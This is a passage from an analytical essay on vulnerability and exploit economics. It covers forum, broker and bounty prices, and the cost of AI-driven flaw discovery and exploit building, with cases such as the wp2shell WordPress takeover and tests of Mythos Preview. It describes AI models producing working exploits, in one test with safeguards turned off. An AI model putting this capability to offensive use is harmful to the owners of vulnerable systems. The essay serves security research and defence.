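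The bigger problem is that the targets have changed. The plugin group, which fits the model best, included Flash Player, which Adobe retired at the end of 2020. The *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) sorts the 884 vulnerabilities added to VulnCheck's KEV list in 2025 by technology. Only 8 were in browsers and 14 in desktop applications, while 191 were in network edge devices such as firewalls, 163 in website management systems, and 104 in server software.

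The finding that attackers use one exploit per version is therefore strongest for software that now accounts for few newly exploited vulnerabilities, and weakest for servers, which matter much more today. Defenders shouldn't rely on this finding to decide that a server is safe once a filter blocks the best-known exploit.

### Did concentration last until 2025?

Attacks were still highly concentrated in 2025, but attackers no longer looked slow to adopt new exploits.

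Allodi and Massacci cite a 2015 finding that about 10% of the vulnerabilities with recorded attacks accounted for about 90% of the attacks. Cyentia's later *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports a similar skew across organisations. Half of all known exploited vulnerabilities never show up in more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one in ten.

VulnCheck's figures for 2025 show that public exploit code makes little difference by itself. Condon and colleagues found such code for 10,480 of that year's vulnerabilities, about 25 times the 422 that attackers had exploited by the end of December. Much of the code was AI-generated, and some of it didn't work.

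The low share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, about 1%, is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. The number of CVEs published each year rose from 6,487 in 2015 to 48,176 in 2025, according to *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, a page from Estonia's information security authority (RIA). If attackers had exploited 400 new vulnerabilities each year, the share would have fallen from 6% to less than 1% with no change in their behaviour.

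Attack volumes are better evidence. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, found that the most targeted vulnerability of 2025 was React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that became public that December. The next two dated from 2017 and 2021, and the seventh was 12 years old. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that in the group's wider list of top targets, 32% were at least ten years old and nearly 40% affected devices that their makers no longer supported.

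Ten years is far longer than the 800 days in the WINE data. Unsupported devices help explain the difference, because their makers have stopped issuing patches and the number of vulnerable machines falls only as owners replace them. With λ at zero, each machine in the earlier example would be worth $50 to the attacker instead of $2.08. But these rankings, like the WINE data, count attempts, and nobody knows how many succeeded.

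React2Shell counts against the prediction that attackers adopt new exploits slowly, at least as a general rule. It took first place for the whole year in about three weeks, and by the end of December VulnCheck had counted 236 working public exploits for it, more than for any earlier vulnerability. This is still consistent with the idea that costs and targets drive attackers' choices. By the simple test from the previous section, an exploit that is free and reaches a huge number of new machines is worth using at once.

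VulnCheck's list of the 50 most routinely targeted vulnerabilities of 2025 can't show whether attackers kept using old exploits, because it includes only vulnerabilities that became public that year. Attackers also had to exploit the vulnerability, and it needed at least one further sign of wide interest, such as 20 public exploits, use by a named ransomware group or use by two named spying groups. Six vendors account for half the list by CyberScoop (2026)'s count: Microsoft had nine, Ivanti five, Fortinet four, VMware three, and SonicWall and Oracle two each.

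Four of Microsoft's nine were in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within a company. Microsoft patched two of them in July 2025, but the patches were incomplete, and attackers soon exploited two more vulnerabilities that got around them. The new exploits were variations on known ones, as with the Internet Explorer pair, so they were probably cheap to make. Unlike that pair, they reached new targets, the machines whose owners had installed the first patches. An attacker had to combine two of the flaws to break in, so counting the four CVEs as four exploits would overstate how much attackers had diversified.

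Other figures suggest a broader range of targets. The 884 additions to VulnCheck's KEV list in 2025 covered 672 products from 518 vendors, and 111 of the vulnerabilities had been public for more than four years before anyone reported an attack. The total was about 15% higher than in 2024, partly because VulnCheck had added new sources. *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)* (Condon, 2026) reports faster growth in early 2026, with new entries up 59% on the same period of 2025. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted only newly published vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 7 or more, and found that the number with confirmed exploitation rose much more steeply in 2025, from 71 to 146.

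Criminal groups also differ widely in how many exploits they use. The extortion group Cl0p needs only a few a year, but it prefers zero-days and uses each in a short campaign against many companies. Its 2023 attack on the file transfer program MOVEit affected an estimated 2,700 organisations. A company may pay a large ransom, so Cl0p can recover the cost of a new exploit from far fewer victims than an attacker who earns a few dollars per machine.

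RondoDox, a network of hijacked devices that appeared in mid-2025, is closer to the model's mass attacker, but it doesn't stick to a few reliable exploits. VulnCheck's decoys recorded it trying 38 vulnerabilities, 32 of them from before 2025 and the oldest from 2013. Condon and colleagues think its operators choose exploits mainly by what is available. The operators started using several vulnerabilities only months after they became public. They gave up on some after a brief trial and kept using others for weeks or months, which makes sense for an attacker who can add another exploit with almost no effort.

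## What exploits sell for and what the prices reveal

In the work-averse model, the decision to build an exploit depends on its fixed cost, but criminals don't publish what they spend. Exploit prices are the closest substitute, though they are easy to misread. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a vulnerability is worth what a particular buyer expects to gain from it, minus costs such as finding the flaw and keeping the exploit working, so it has no intrinsic price. Exploits trade in three separate markets, and the buyers in each pay for different things.

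### Three markets

Mass attackers buy exploits on criminal forums, mostly n-days. A seller can sell the same code many times, so buyers normally don't get exclusive use of it. They can rarely test the code before paying, so they rely on the seller's reputation. Anyone who buys a standalone exploit has to adapt and maintain it, while renting an exploit kit includes upkeep. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi describes kit sellers who added exploits, kept disguising the old ones and supplied a flow of victims.

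Intelligence and military agencies often buy zero-day exploits through brokers, who buy them from researchers and refine them into finished tools, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. The agencies pay mainly for secrecy, because an exploit is most useful before the vendor learns of the flaw. They also usually require exclusivity and continued maintenance, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, so the price includes future work on the exploit.

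A bug bounty pays a researcher to report a flaw so that the vendor can fix it. The buyer needs proof that the flaw is real, not a reliable attack tool, and has no use for the exploit once the patch is out. The largest multi-vendor programme is the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), run by the security company TrendAI. According to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, ZDI pays less than brokers because brokers are paying for a flaw that stays secret, so that their customers can use it in attacks.

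Published figures also come from different stages of a deal. A forum listing gives the seller's asking price, and a broker's price list gives the most the broker promises to pay. Only a completed sale shows what a buyer paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) gives examples of how far these can differ. The Italian surveillance company Hacking Team, whose emails leaked in 2015, paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit after the seller had asked for $150,000. In 2007, a US agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. A different agency offered $10,000 for the same exploit. AI agents did the research for this compilation, and its table of "court-confirmed" sales includes leaked emails and press reports, so its figures are leads to check rather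 than firm evidence.

### A Russian criminal market, 2010–2017

Allodi spent about six months building a false identity to get into a Russian forum, which the study calls RuMarket, and then searched its commercial section for CVE identifiers. The search was followed by an examination of about 3,000 posts in 194 threads, leaving out sellers the forum had banned or members had reported as cheats. The sample runs from July 2010 to April 2017 and contains the 89 exploits mentioned earlier, which 22 sellers offered in 38 packages.

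| What the buyer got | Packages | Median number of exploits | Median price | Price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone exploit | 26 | 1 | $3,000 | $100–$8,000 |
| Malware containing an exploit | 6 | 1 | $1,250 | $420–$4,000 |
| Exploit kit, rented for about three weeks | 6 | 7 | $400 | $150–$2,000 |

These are advertised prices, but many of the packages probably sold. In a trial sample, Allodi found evidence of trade in the replies to five of the nine adverts that named a CVE. The sample's only advert for a zero-day got 44 replies, but they showed no sign of a sale.

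A criminal who buys an exploit pays the purchase price instead of the cost of building one. In the earlier example, each newly reachable system was worth $2.08, so a $3,000 exploit pays for itself at about 1,440 systems, compared with 24,000 for one that costs $50,000 to build. Someone who rents a kit has almost no fixed cost, but the rent is a running cost, so they should stop when three weeks of victims bring in less than $400. Like upkeep, rent gives attackers a reason to drop old exploits.

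Prices varied enormously even for the same software. When standalone exploits were sold as a package, Allodi estimated the price of each by dividing the package price equally among them. One package of four Java exploits came to $25 each, while another seller wanted $5,000 for a single Java exploit. The median price was $4,000 for Microsoft Office exploits and $150 for Flash exploits. Older exploits tended to be cheaper. Allodi estimated that Java exploits lost value much faster than those for Microsoft or Adobe products, but the Java estimate is based on only the two Java listings above.

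New exploits reached the market a median of 93 days after the vulnerability became public. The median was 75 days for standalone exploits and 294 days for exploits that first appeared in a kit. At the patching rate in the worked example, only about 2.5% of vulnerable systems would remain unpatched after 294 days. Since customers still rented the kits, many home users were probably patching much more slowly than that. The delay before listing fell by about 30% a year, though part of that fall may reflect when the data begin, because the first kits arrived with a stock of exploits for old flaws.

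The median gap between new exploits for the same software platform was 175 days. A quarter arrived within 62 days of the previous one, and another quarter took more than 401. This slow pace is evidence against an all-powerful attacker, but the gap measures supply on one forum, not how long any attacker kept using an exploit. Sellers lost interest in exploits fairly quickly. Three-quarters of the exploits that reappeared in another package did so within 184 days of first going on sale, whereas attackers in the Symantec records still favoured repeat attacks for about 800 days.

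Allodi then checked which of the exploits' vulnerabilities appeared in Symantec's data on mass attacks. The check covered only the 78 exploits on sale for at least a year, so that attacks had time to appear. Symantec had recorded attacks on the vulnerabilities used by 66 of them. In the fullest regression, the odds of a recorded attack roughly doubled when an advert had twice as many replies, and halved when the package price was twice as high.

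The price effect fits the work-averse model, since fewer criminals can profit from an expensive exploit. But cheap exploits may also sell to careless buyers whose attacks are easier for Symantec to notice. Only 12 of the 78 exploits had no recorded attacks, a very small number for separating the effects of price, popularity and severity. The study shows that trade and attacks are correlated, but it doesn't show that lower prices cause more attacks.

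### Forum requests and listings, 2023–2026

TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* covers English- and Russian-language forums from January 2023 to January 2026. The researchers tried to exclude scammers and sellers with poor reputations, but they bought no exploits, so they couldn't confirm that any worked. Besides sellers' listings, they studied posts from people looking for exploits, which show what buyers couldn't easily get.

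Of the exploits people requested, 70.14% were for vulnerabilities more than two years old, and nearly 8% were for ones 10 to 15 years old. Most buyers who named a price would pay at least $5,000, and one offered $50,000 for vulnerabilities in Outlook, WordPress and Fortinet products.

The 70.14% figure probably overstates how old the flaws were when people requested exploits for them. TrendAI describes a 2011 vulnerability as 15 years old, so it seems to have measured every flaw's age as of 2026. If so, an early 2023 request for an exploit for a 2022 flaw would count as a request for an old one, even though the flaw was fairly new then. Flaws from 2022 made up 18.75% of the requests, so the correction could be large.

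TrendAI found that 31% of the exploits buyers requested were for vulnerabilities on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, compared with 68.18% of the exploits on sale. Sellers probably concentrate on flaws that attackers have already shown to be useful, while buyers post requests when they can't find what they want. Nearly half the requests were for exploits of Apple products, but most of the exploits on sale were for Microsoft products. TrendAI doesn't say how many posts it studied. Its breakdown by product is consistent with a total of 176 requests, and the 68.18% figure could represent as few as 15 of 22 exploits on sale.

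The continuing demand for old exploits supports the idea that attackers reuse them. In February 2026, TrendAI still found more than 270,000 systems exposed to SMBGhost, a Windows flaw from 2020. But a criminal who offers $5,000 for an exploit for such a flaw evidently doesn't have one and doesn't expect to make one for less, so working exploits were not yet abundant, at least for these buyers.

TrendAI gives a price range of $500 to $115,000 per copy, but some prices in its table of typical n-day prices are higher. The table lists exploits for VMware ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine, at over $1 million, and exploits for Cisco products at up to $150,000. The $100,000 average for Microsoft exploits is also doubtful, because TrendAI's example listing offered an exploit for a known Windows vulnerability for $10,000 and a Windows zero-day for $150,000. The n-day table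 may include some zero-day prices.

### What brokers and bounties offer

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, publishes the most detailed current price list. In its 2024 announcement, which Security Affairs quotes, it offered between $10,000 and $9 million per submission. *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the list as it stood on 4 April 2026. The highest offer on that list is $5–7 million for an exploit chain that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. An exploit chain combines several exploits, each of which gets past a different defence.

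The table below compares some of Crowdfense's offers with the figures in TrendAI's forum study, which also gives typical ZDI payments.

| Product | Forum price, n-day | Crowdfense offer, zero-day | ZDI payment, zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi | Over $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $100,000–$150,000 |
| Microsoft Office | $100,000 | $500,000 (Word or Excel) | $100,000 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | $100,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
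| Firefox | $5,000–$100,000 | $300,000 (full chain) | $50,000–$100,000 |
| Cisco | $10,000–$150,000 | $100,000 | Not given |
| Fortinet | $3,000–$10,000 | $100,000 | Not given |
| Printers | $2,500 | Not given | $7,500–$10,000 |

The forum price for ESXi looks even less credible in this comparison, because it would mean that criminals pay more than twice as much for a copy of an exploit for a known flaw as Crowdfense offers for a zero-day. The Fortinet row is more plausible, since the zero-day offer is at least ten times the price of an n-day exploit.

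Brokers can pay far less than their highest public offers. SecurityWeek reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero publicly offered $20 million for the most valuable exploits. According to ForkLog, Peter Williams stole eight zero-day exploits from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, an average of about $162,500 each. The $20 million offer could still have been real, because it was only for the most valuable exploits, the eight may have been much less powerful, and someone selling stolen goods is in a poor position to bargain.

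Bounty payments are better documented because the buyers report what they pay. ForkLog puts ZDI's ordinary payments at $500 to $150,000. Google paid about $17 million in bounties in 2025, and its largest single reward was $605,000 in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws. But the programmes set these prices themselves, so if AI made vulnerabilities much easier to find, a programme would probably receive many more reports long before it lowered its rewards.

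### From price to cost

Suppose a seller spends C to build an exploit and sells n copies at price p. The seller breaks even if

n·p ≥ C

In an exclusive sale, n is 1, so a sensible seller would have planned to spend no more than the price. That spending includes failed attempts. If one project in four succeeds, the price of the successful one has to cover the cost of all four.

A forum price sets no such limit unless we know the number of buyers. If 25 people pay $3,000 each, the $75,000 total more than covers an exploit that cost $50,000. A low price also doesn't show that an exploit was cheap to build. Once the exploit exists, its builder gains from any sale that brings in more than it costs to serve that customer. Four Java exploits could therefore sell for $100 even if they had taken months to write.

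Scarcity can also keep an exploit's price far above the cost of making it. Buyers won't pay more than they expect to gain, but a seller with the only working exploit can charge close to that amount, however little it cost to make. If two sellers have equivalent exploits, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which pushes the price towards the cost of supplying another copy. RuMarket's administrators once blocked a member from selling a Windows exploit for $3,000 because the code was public or soon would be. Publication doesn't change what an exploit cost to make, but it lets buyers get the code for free.

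The premium for exclusivity is easiest to see where brokers and bounty programmes buy similar exploits. At ZDI's 2024 contest in Ireland, researchers won $3,000 to $25,000 for breaking into a home router. Crowdfense offers $50,000 for router exploits, at least twice as much. For phones, *Edge Under Siege* puts the difference at 20 to 40 times. The phone comparison isn't exact, because Crowdfense's highest price is for attacks that need no action by the victim, which are harder to build. Still, the size of the gap suggests secrecy is worth far more when a government wants to spy on particular people than when the target is an ordinary router.

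Flash exploits show the same pattern. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists three Flash zero-days that Hacking Team bought without exclusivity between 2013 and 2015, for $39,000 to $45,000 each. On RuMarket, the most expensive standalone Flash exploit was about $1,500. Finding an unknown flaw adds to the builder's costs, but part of the price difference must come from the buyer's advantage over defenders who have no patch.

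These prices are therefore poor evidence of what discovery alone costs. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* estimates that finding one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine with AI costs about $4, while Crowdfense offers up to $3 million for a complete Chrome chain on a phone. Both figures can be right, because a buyer of the chain also gets the other exploits in it, reliability and secrecy.

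### Which price changes would indicate abundance?

AI could lower the price of exploits without lowering the cost of building them. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that a zero-day in software that AI systems search heavily is already "halfway to n". The vendor doesn't know about it yet, but someone else may find it at any time, so a buyer can't count on having it for long. In the worked example, if systems closed twice as fast, the value of each would fall from $2.08 to about $1.06, and buyers would pay about half as much for the exploit.

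AI could also raise some prices. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, points out that people who ask the same public model similar questions will find many of the same flaws. Those findings lose their exclusivity almost at once, which raises the value of a flaw that only one person can find. Faster patching would also break exploits that governments already own, so they would have to buy replacements. d'Antoine expects the market could swing quickly between too much supply and too little.

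Interpreting a fall in price therefore requires knowing how many exploits sold. If prices for equivalent exploits fall while sales rise, production has probably become cheaper. If sales fall too, buyers have probably lost interest. The exploits compared must target the same software, give the same access and be equally exclusive, or a change in what sellers offer could look like a change in price.

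N-day exploits are the best place to look for signs that exploits have become abundant, because the flaw is already public and secrecy explains less of the price. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) gives a median cost of $25.42 for AI to build an exploit from a patch and the vendor's advisory. If criminals can do the same, they should stop paying thousands of dollars for a basic n-day exploit. Sellers could still charge for reliability and upkeep, but they would have to offer more than code that works on a test machine. Requests for exploits of old, well-documented flaws should also become rare.

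### No clear fall in 2026

No 2026 price series appears to show such a fall. The TrendAI forum study combines three years of prices and ends in January 2026, so it can't show a change during 2026. Crowdfense's highest phone offers were the same in 2026 as in 2024, but it may just not have updated its list. Operation Zero's chief executive has said that rival brokers probably pay more than their publicly listed prices because their lists are out of date.

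This also weakens Vlcek's argument that prices prove discovery isn't becoming a commodity. Vlcek, who writes for a company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, says the highest broker offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million "today". The last figure matches Crowdfense's 2024 programme, so it can't reflect the effects of AI in 2026. All the figures are for the hardest targets, where cheap discovery would lower prices last. Vlcek accepts that simpler discovery and reproducing known exploits have already lost most of their value.

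Individual exploits listed in 2026 are still expensive. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a WordPress zero-day for $105,000 and a Microsoft Exchange zero-day for $200,000, both from May. Crowdfense, a broker, offers up to $500,000 for a WordPress exploit and $250,000 for an Exchange exploit. The WordPress listing is 79% below Crowdfense's figure, but this doesn't show that prices fell, because one figure is a criminal's asking price and the other is a broker's maximum. The WordPress seller may be asking for less because they can't deal with brokers or plan to sell several copies, or they may not have a working exploit.

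Another seller that month wanted $11,000 for a vulnerability said to affect about 1,000 systems, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026). That is about $11 per system, more than five times the value of a system in the worked example. A mass attacker earning a few dollars per machine would lose money at that price. Either each system is worth much more to some buyers, perhaps ransomware groups, or the seller is asking too much.

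The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied zero-day listings from January to October 2026, but the press reports on its findings give no prices. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that some deals closed in less than six hours. These quick sales suggest that buyers still found good exploits scarce, although they may also have feared that someone else would soon find the same flaw.

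WordPress accounted for 15% of the listings, nearly all for third-party add-ons. One seller offered five vulnerabilities in a single add-on, and another offered seven in a group of add-ons. These bundles are only weak evidence that flaws have become easy to find in less carefully checked code, because RuMarket sellers were bundling exploits long before AI.

According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the vulnerabilities in BI.ZONE's study never received a public description. If most of them were real, sellers were still keeping flaws secret while defenders used AI to search for them. But the 77% may include fake vulnerabilities, which would never receive a public description either.

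Bounty payments don't appear to have fallen either. ZDI's contest in Ireland paid $1.2 million in 2026, according to SecurityWeek, up from about $1.07 million in 2024. The total depends on how many entries succeed and which products the organisers include, so it doesn't measure price.

The clearest fall in criminal prices came before modern AI. On RuMarket, kit rents fell by about 24% a year, while the price of malware packages containing exploits rose by about 54%. Each trend is based on at most six packages. Kit rents probably fell because sellers could spread their costs over many customers. The lower rents made exploits cheaper to use, but there is no sign that exploits became cheaper to build.

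## What AI has made cheaper and what it has not

Exploit prices showed no clear fall in 2026, but companies that use AI to search for vulnerabilities have started publishing their costs. Their figures range from five cents to $20,000, largely because they count different work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* against treating a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw and a working exploit as the same product. An exploit's fixed cost is the cost of finding a flaw, proving it is real, building the exploit and making it reliable. AI has clearly made the first three cheaper. There appears to be no published dollar figure for making an exploit reliable.

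### The $25 WordPress exploit

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search the core code of WordPress, which runs about a third of the web. The company's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how the model reported a flaw that let a stranger read a site's database. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's machine.) Kues doubted this because WordPress core is well defended, and set up a fresh site to test it. Within minutes, the model had retrieved the administrator's email address. About four hours later, it had found a way to take over the whole site. The attack, called wp2shell, combines two vulnerabilities and took just over ten hours to produce.

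The work used half of Kues's weekly allowance on a $200 subscription, or about $25. The $500,000 in the title is what brokers offer for this kind of exploit, 20,000 times as much. Such exploits were expensive before AI could write them. In 2021, the broker Zerodium temporarily offered $300,000 for one, according to *Zerodium will pay $300K for WordPress RCE exploits* (Paganini, 2021). The exploit had to work on a default installation without plugins, a login or any user action, and wp2shell meets all of these conditions.

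The two figures measure different things. The $500,000 is the maximum a broker offers for an exploit that stays secret, and Kues reported the flaw to WordPress instead of selling it. The $25 is a share of a flat subscription fee. Later accounts, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, describe it as the computing cost, but the same work could cost a customer who pays by usage much more.

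The $25 also excludes Kues's labour and any searches of other software that found nothing. Kues chose the target, directed the model, tested its claims and spent the next day working out what it had done and preparing a report. At an assumed $100 an hour, one eight-hour day would cost $800, or 32 times the AI bill. Even so, the saving was very large. Kues is certain that nobody could have found and completed the attack in ten hours without AI.

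WordPress released a patch on Friday 17 July and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Wordfence, which sells a WordPress firewall, reports in *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) that it recorded the first probe at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt to use one of the flaws 13 minutes later. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that public exploit code appeared within hours of the patch, although Wordfence dates the code's circulation to 18–19 July. Kues had held back the technical details to give site owners the weekend to update, and published them on 20 July. That day, Ullrich's *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026) confirmed that attacks were under way. Ullrich's honeypots had recorded only checks for vulnerable sites, but a reader had captured a complete attack.

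Wordfence went on to block more than 11 million attempts, according to its *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026). That count covers only attacks on customers with the paid firewall rule, a small part of its user base. Ten internet addresses sent about 4 million of the attempts. Yet Wordfence saw no surge in compromised sites or requests for help. It credits the forced updates, firewall rules at hosting companies and the flaw's discovery only two WordPress releases after it appeared. Some owners may not have noticed a break-in, but Wordfence sells clean-up services, so it has no obvious reason to play down the damage.

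These attackers probably didn't need cheap discovery, because they could start from the patch and the public exploit code. Forced updates also made each site worth less to them. If the updates patched 90% of vulnerable sites in two days (an invented figure), a site that brings in $10 a year would be worth about two cents to an attacker at launch, compared with $2.08 in the earlier example.

### Paying for the runs that fail

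A low cost per run can still mean a high cost per finding. If a search costs $25 and one search in 200 finds a serious flaw, each finding costs $5,000 on average, including the searches that find nothing. A budget of $5,000 covers 200 searches, which have only a 63% chance of finding at least one such flaw. A 95% chance requires about 600 searches, or $15,000.

Someone also has to check the results. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed finding as

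(cost of searching + cost of checking) / number of confirmed findings

If 40 of the 200 searches report a flaw, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends 45 minutes checking each report, checking adds $3,000 and brings the cost of finding the one real flaw to $8,000. At $2.08 per system, an attacker would need to reach about 3,800 systems to recover that cost, compared with 12 if the flaw had cost $25.

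Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show the same gap. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, using a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. The full search took 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, about 400 times as much. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

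The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average was about $500. But that average doesn't show the cost of finding a flaw that an attacker can use. The OpenBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, so a thief would have little use for it. A search of the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several flaws. Carlini and colleagues think the one they describe in detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

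### Cheap flaws in WordPress plugins

Flaws cost much less to find in software that few people have checked. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built an AI system in three days and used it to scan WordPress plugins. In 72 hours, it found more than 300 critical zero-days at an average cost of about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*. That average appears to be the campaign's total cost divided by the number of flaws. If so, it includes searches that found nothing, which makes it a better measure than the cost of one successful run.

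The $20 doesn't include human checking. The team verified every flaw by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each, or 150 to 300 hours for 300 flaws. At $100 an hour, that would add $50 to $100 per flaw. Human checking therefore probably accounted for most of the cost of these findings, even though the AI system had already removed more than 80% of the false alarms.

TrendAI's Steven Yu warned that the $20 figure depends heavily on the quality of the code. Unpaid volunteers with no security budget maintain many of the more than one million plugins. Finding a flaw in well-tested commercial software would cost more than $20. Neglected plugins may still attract mass attackers if enough sites use them. An attacker would break even on a flaw that cost $120 in total after compromising about 58 systems, not counting the cost of making a reliable exploit.

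The cost of checking a reported flaw depends on its type. Standard tools can confirm automatically that a program has mishandled memory. Anthropic used an earlier model to find 112 such bugs in Firefox, and all of them were real. No equally dependable tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login check that someone can bypass. AI may also make checking cheaper. Wordfence already uses an AI system to sort reports from its human researchers and its own AI, according to its *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026).

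Repeated searches of the same code also become less productive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had run several AI scanners on its code before they received results from Mythos Preview. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The first search of a neglected plugin may cost $20 per flaw, but the tenth will cost more.

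More discoveries don't prove that each one has become cheaper. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in AI credits to its partners' searches. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less certain.

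### A proof for $2.83

AI can often prove very cheaply that a known flaw is real. The lowest published costs are for small JavaScript packages. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of five cents in AI fees per valid exploit. The tests covered four familiar types of flaw, and turning an exploit for a single package into an attack on a website that uses it still takes much more work.

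Quantro Security, which sells AI systems for managing security risks, ran a much larger test. Its agents received 3,029 publicly known vulnerabilities and produced working proofs of concept for 2,183 of them, or 72%. The median cost was $2.83 and the median time 11 minutes, according to its *The $3 Exploit* (2026).

For each vulnerability, the system built a copy of the affected software and attacked it. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a result specified in advance. *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) describes two controls. The same attack had to fail on the patched version, and a harmless input had to fail to produce the specified result on the vulnerable version. These controls rule out many false successes, such as a test that reports success whatever the input. A second company, Loginsoft, checked 998 of the results, but it wasn't fully independent because it had also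 supplied vulnerability data for the study.

The 72% success rate applies to software that Quantro could rebuild in a test environment, most of it open source. The rate may be much lower for commercial products and specialised devices, including many of the firewalls that attackers now target. The $2.83 figure is the median cost of a successful proof, so it excludes the 846 failures. Failed attempts can be expensive because an agent may keep trying until its budget runs out. If each failure cost $20, the failures would add nearly $8 to the average cost of a success.

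Other tests have produced higher costs. Anyday Security's median cost for building an exploit from a patch was $25.42. Anthropic spent about $2,200 to produce 18 crash proofs for recently patched Windows flaws, or roughly $120 each. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 21 flaws without the source code. Windows is probably a harder target than most of Quantro's sample, so the higher cost is unsurprising.

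### From a crash to a working exploit

Xiao and colleagues also measured the cost of building full exploits for the same Windows flaws, which makes theirs the clearest comparison between proving a flaw and exploiting it. Mythos Preview built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, around 16 times the cost of a crash proof.

All eight exploits give full control of a Windows machine to someone who already has limited access to it. A criminal attacking strangers' computers would first need another way in, so the whole attack would have a fixed cost above $2,000. But the exploits work on one of the most widely used operating systems, and an attacker earning $2.08 per system would need only about 960 new systems to recover $2,000.

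A Linux exploit cost Carlini and colleagues less than $1,000 and took half a day. This is again the cost of a successful attempt. They gave the model 100 known flaws, it chose 40 that looked exploitable, and slightly more than half of its attempts worked. The exploit also needed a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant.

The cost of developing an exploit depends on the target's defences as well as on the AI. Mythos Preview took several hours, without human help, to find a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and write an exploit that gave a stranger complete control of a server. Several of the usual protections did not apply to that part of the code. The model also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely.

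A broader test, *ExploitGym*, gave models two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, with some standard defences turned off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The test's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws were probably exploitable in this way, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly 27% of those. Anyone using AI to build exploits for flaws like these would have to pay for many failed attempts.

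These results came from spring 2026 models, when criminals couldn't simply buy access to the strongest one. In a test on 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview built eight exploits, while Anthropic's best public model, with its safeguards turned off, built two. But access was widening, and by July Kues could produce wp2shell with a model that came with a subscription.

### Reliability still lacks a price

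Mass attackers can tolerate an exploit that sometimes fails, but each failure reduces income and may alert a defender. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues note in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because a buyer may get only one attempt.

The best evidence comes from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It covers 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. To reach the top level, an exploit had to keep working when rerun with the program's memory arranged differently. Mythos Preview reached that level for 21 flaws, and no other model reached it for any under the same conditions. For one flaw, Mythos Preview's exploit worked nearly every time, while the public exploits for it depended on chance.

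AI can therefore do some of the expert work that makes an exploit reliable. But ExploitBench tested each exploit on a single, known version of the software. The cost of adapting an exploit to other people's machines may be the largest unknown in how AI changes attacker economics.

Exploits for some flaws probably cost little to adapt. Kues says wp2shell works on any standard installation of the affected versions. Exploits that depend on the exact layout of a program's memory tend to need more adjustment. Mass attackers who use AI may therefore prefer flaws like those in wp2shell, even if AI can find both kinds at the same price.

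### Open-weight models

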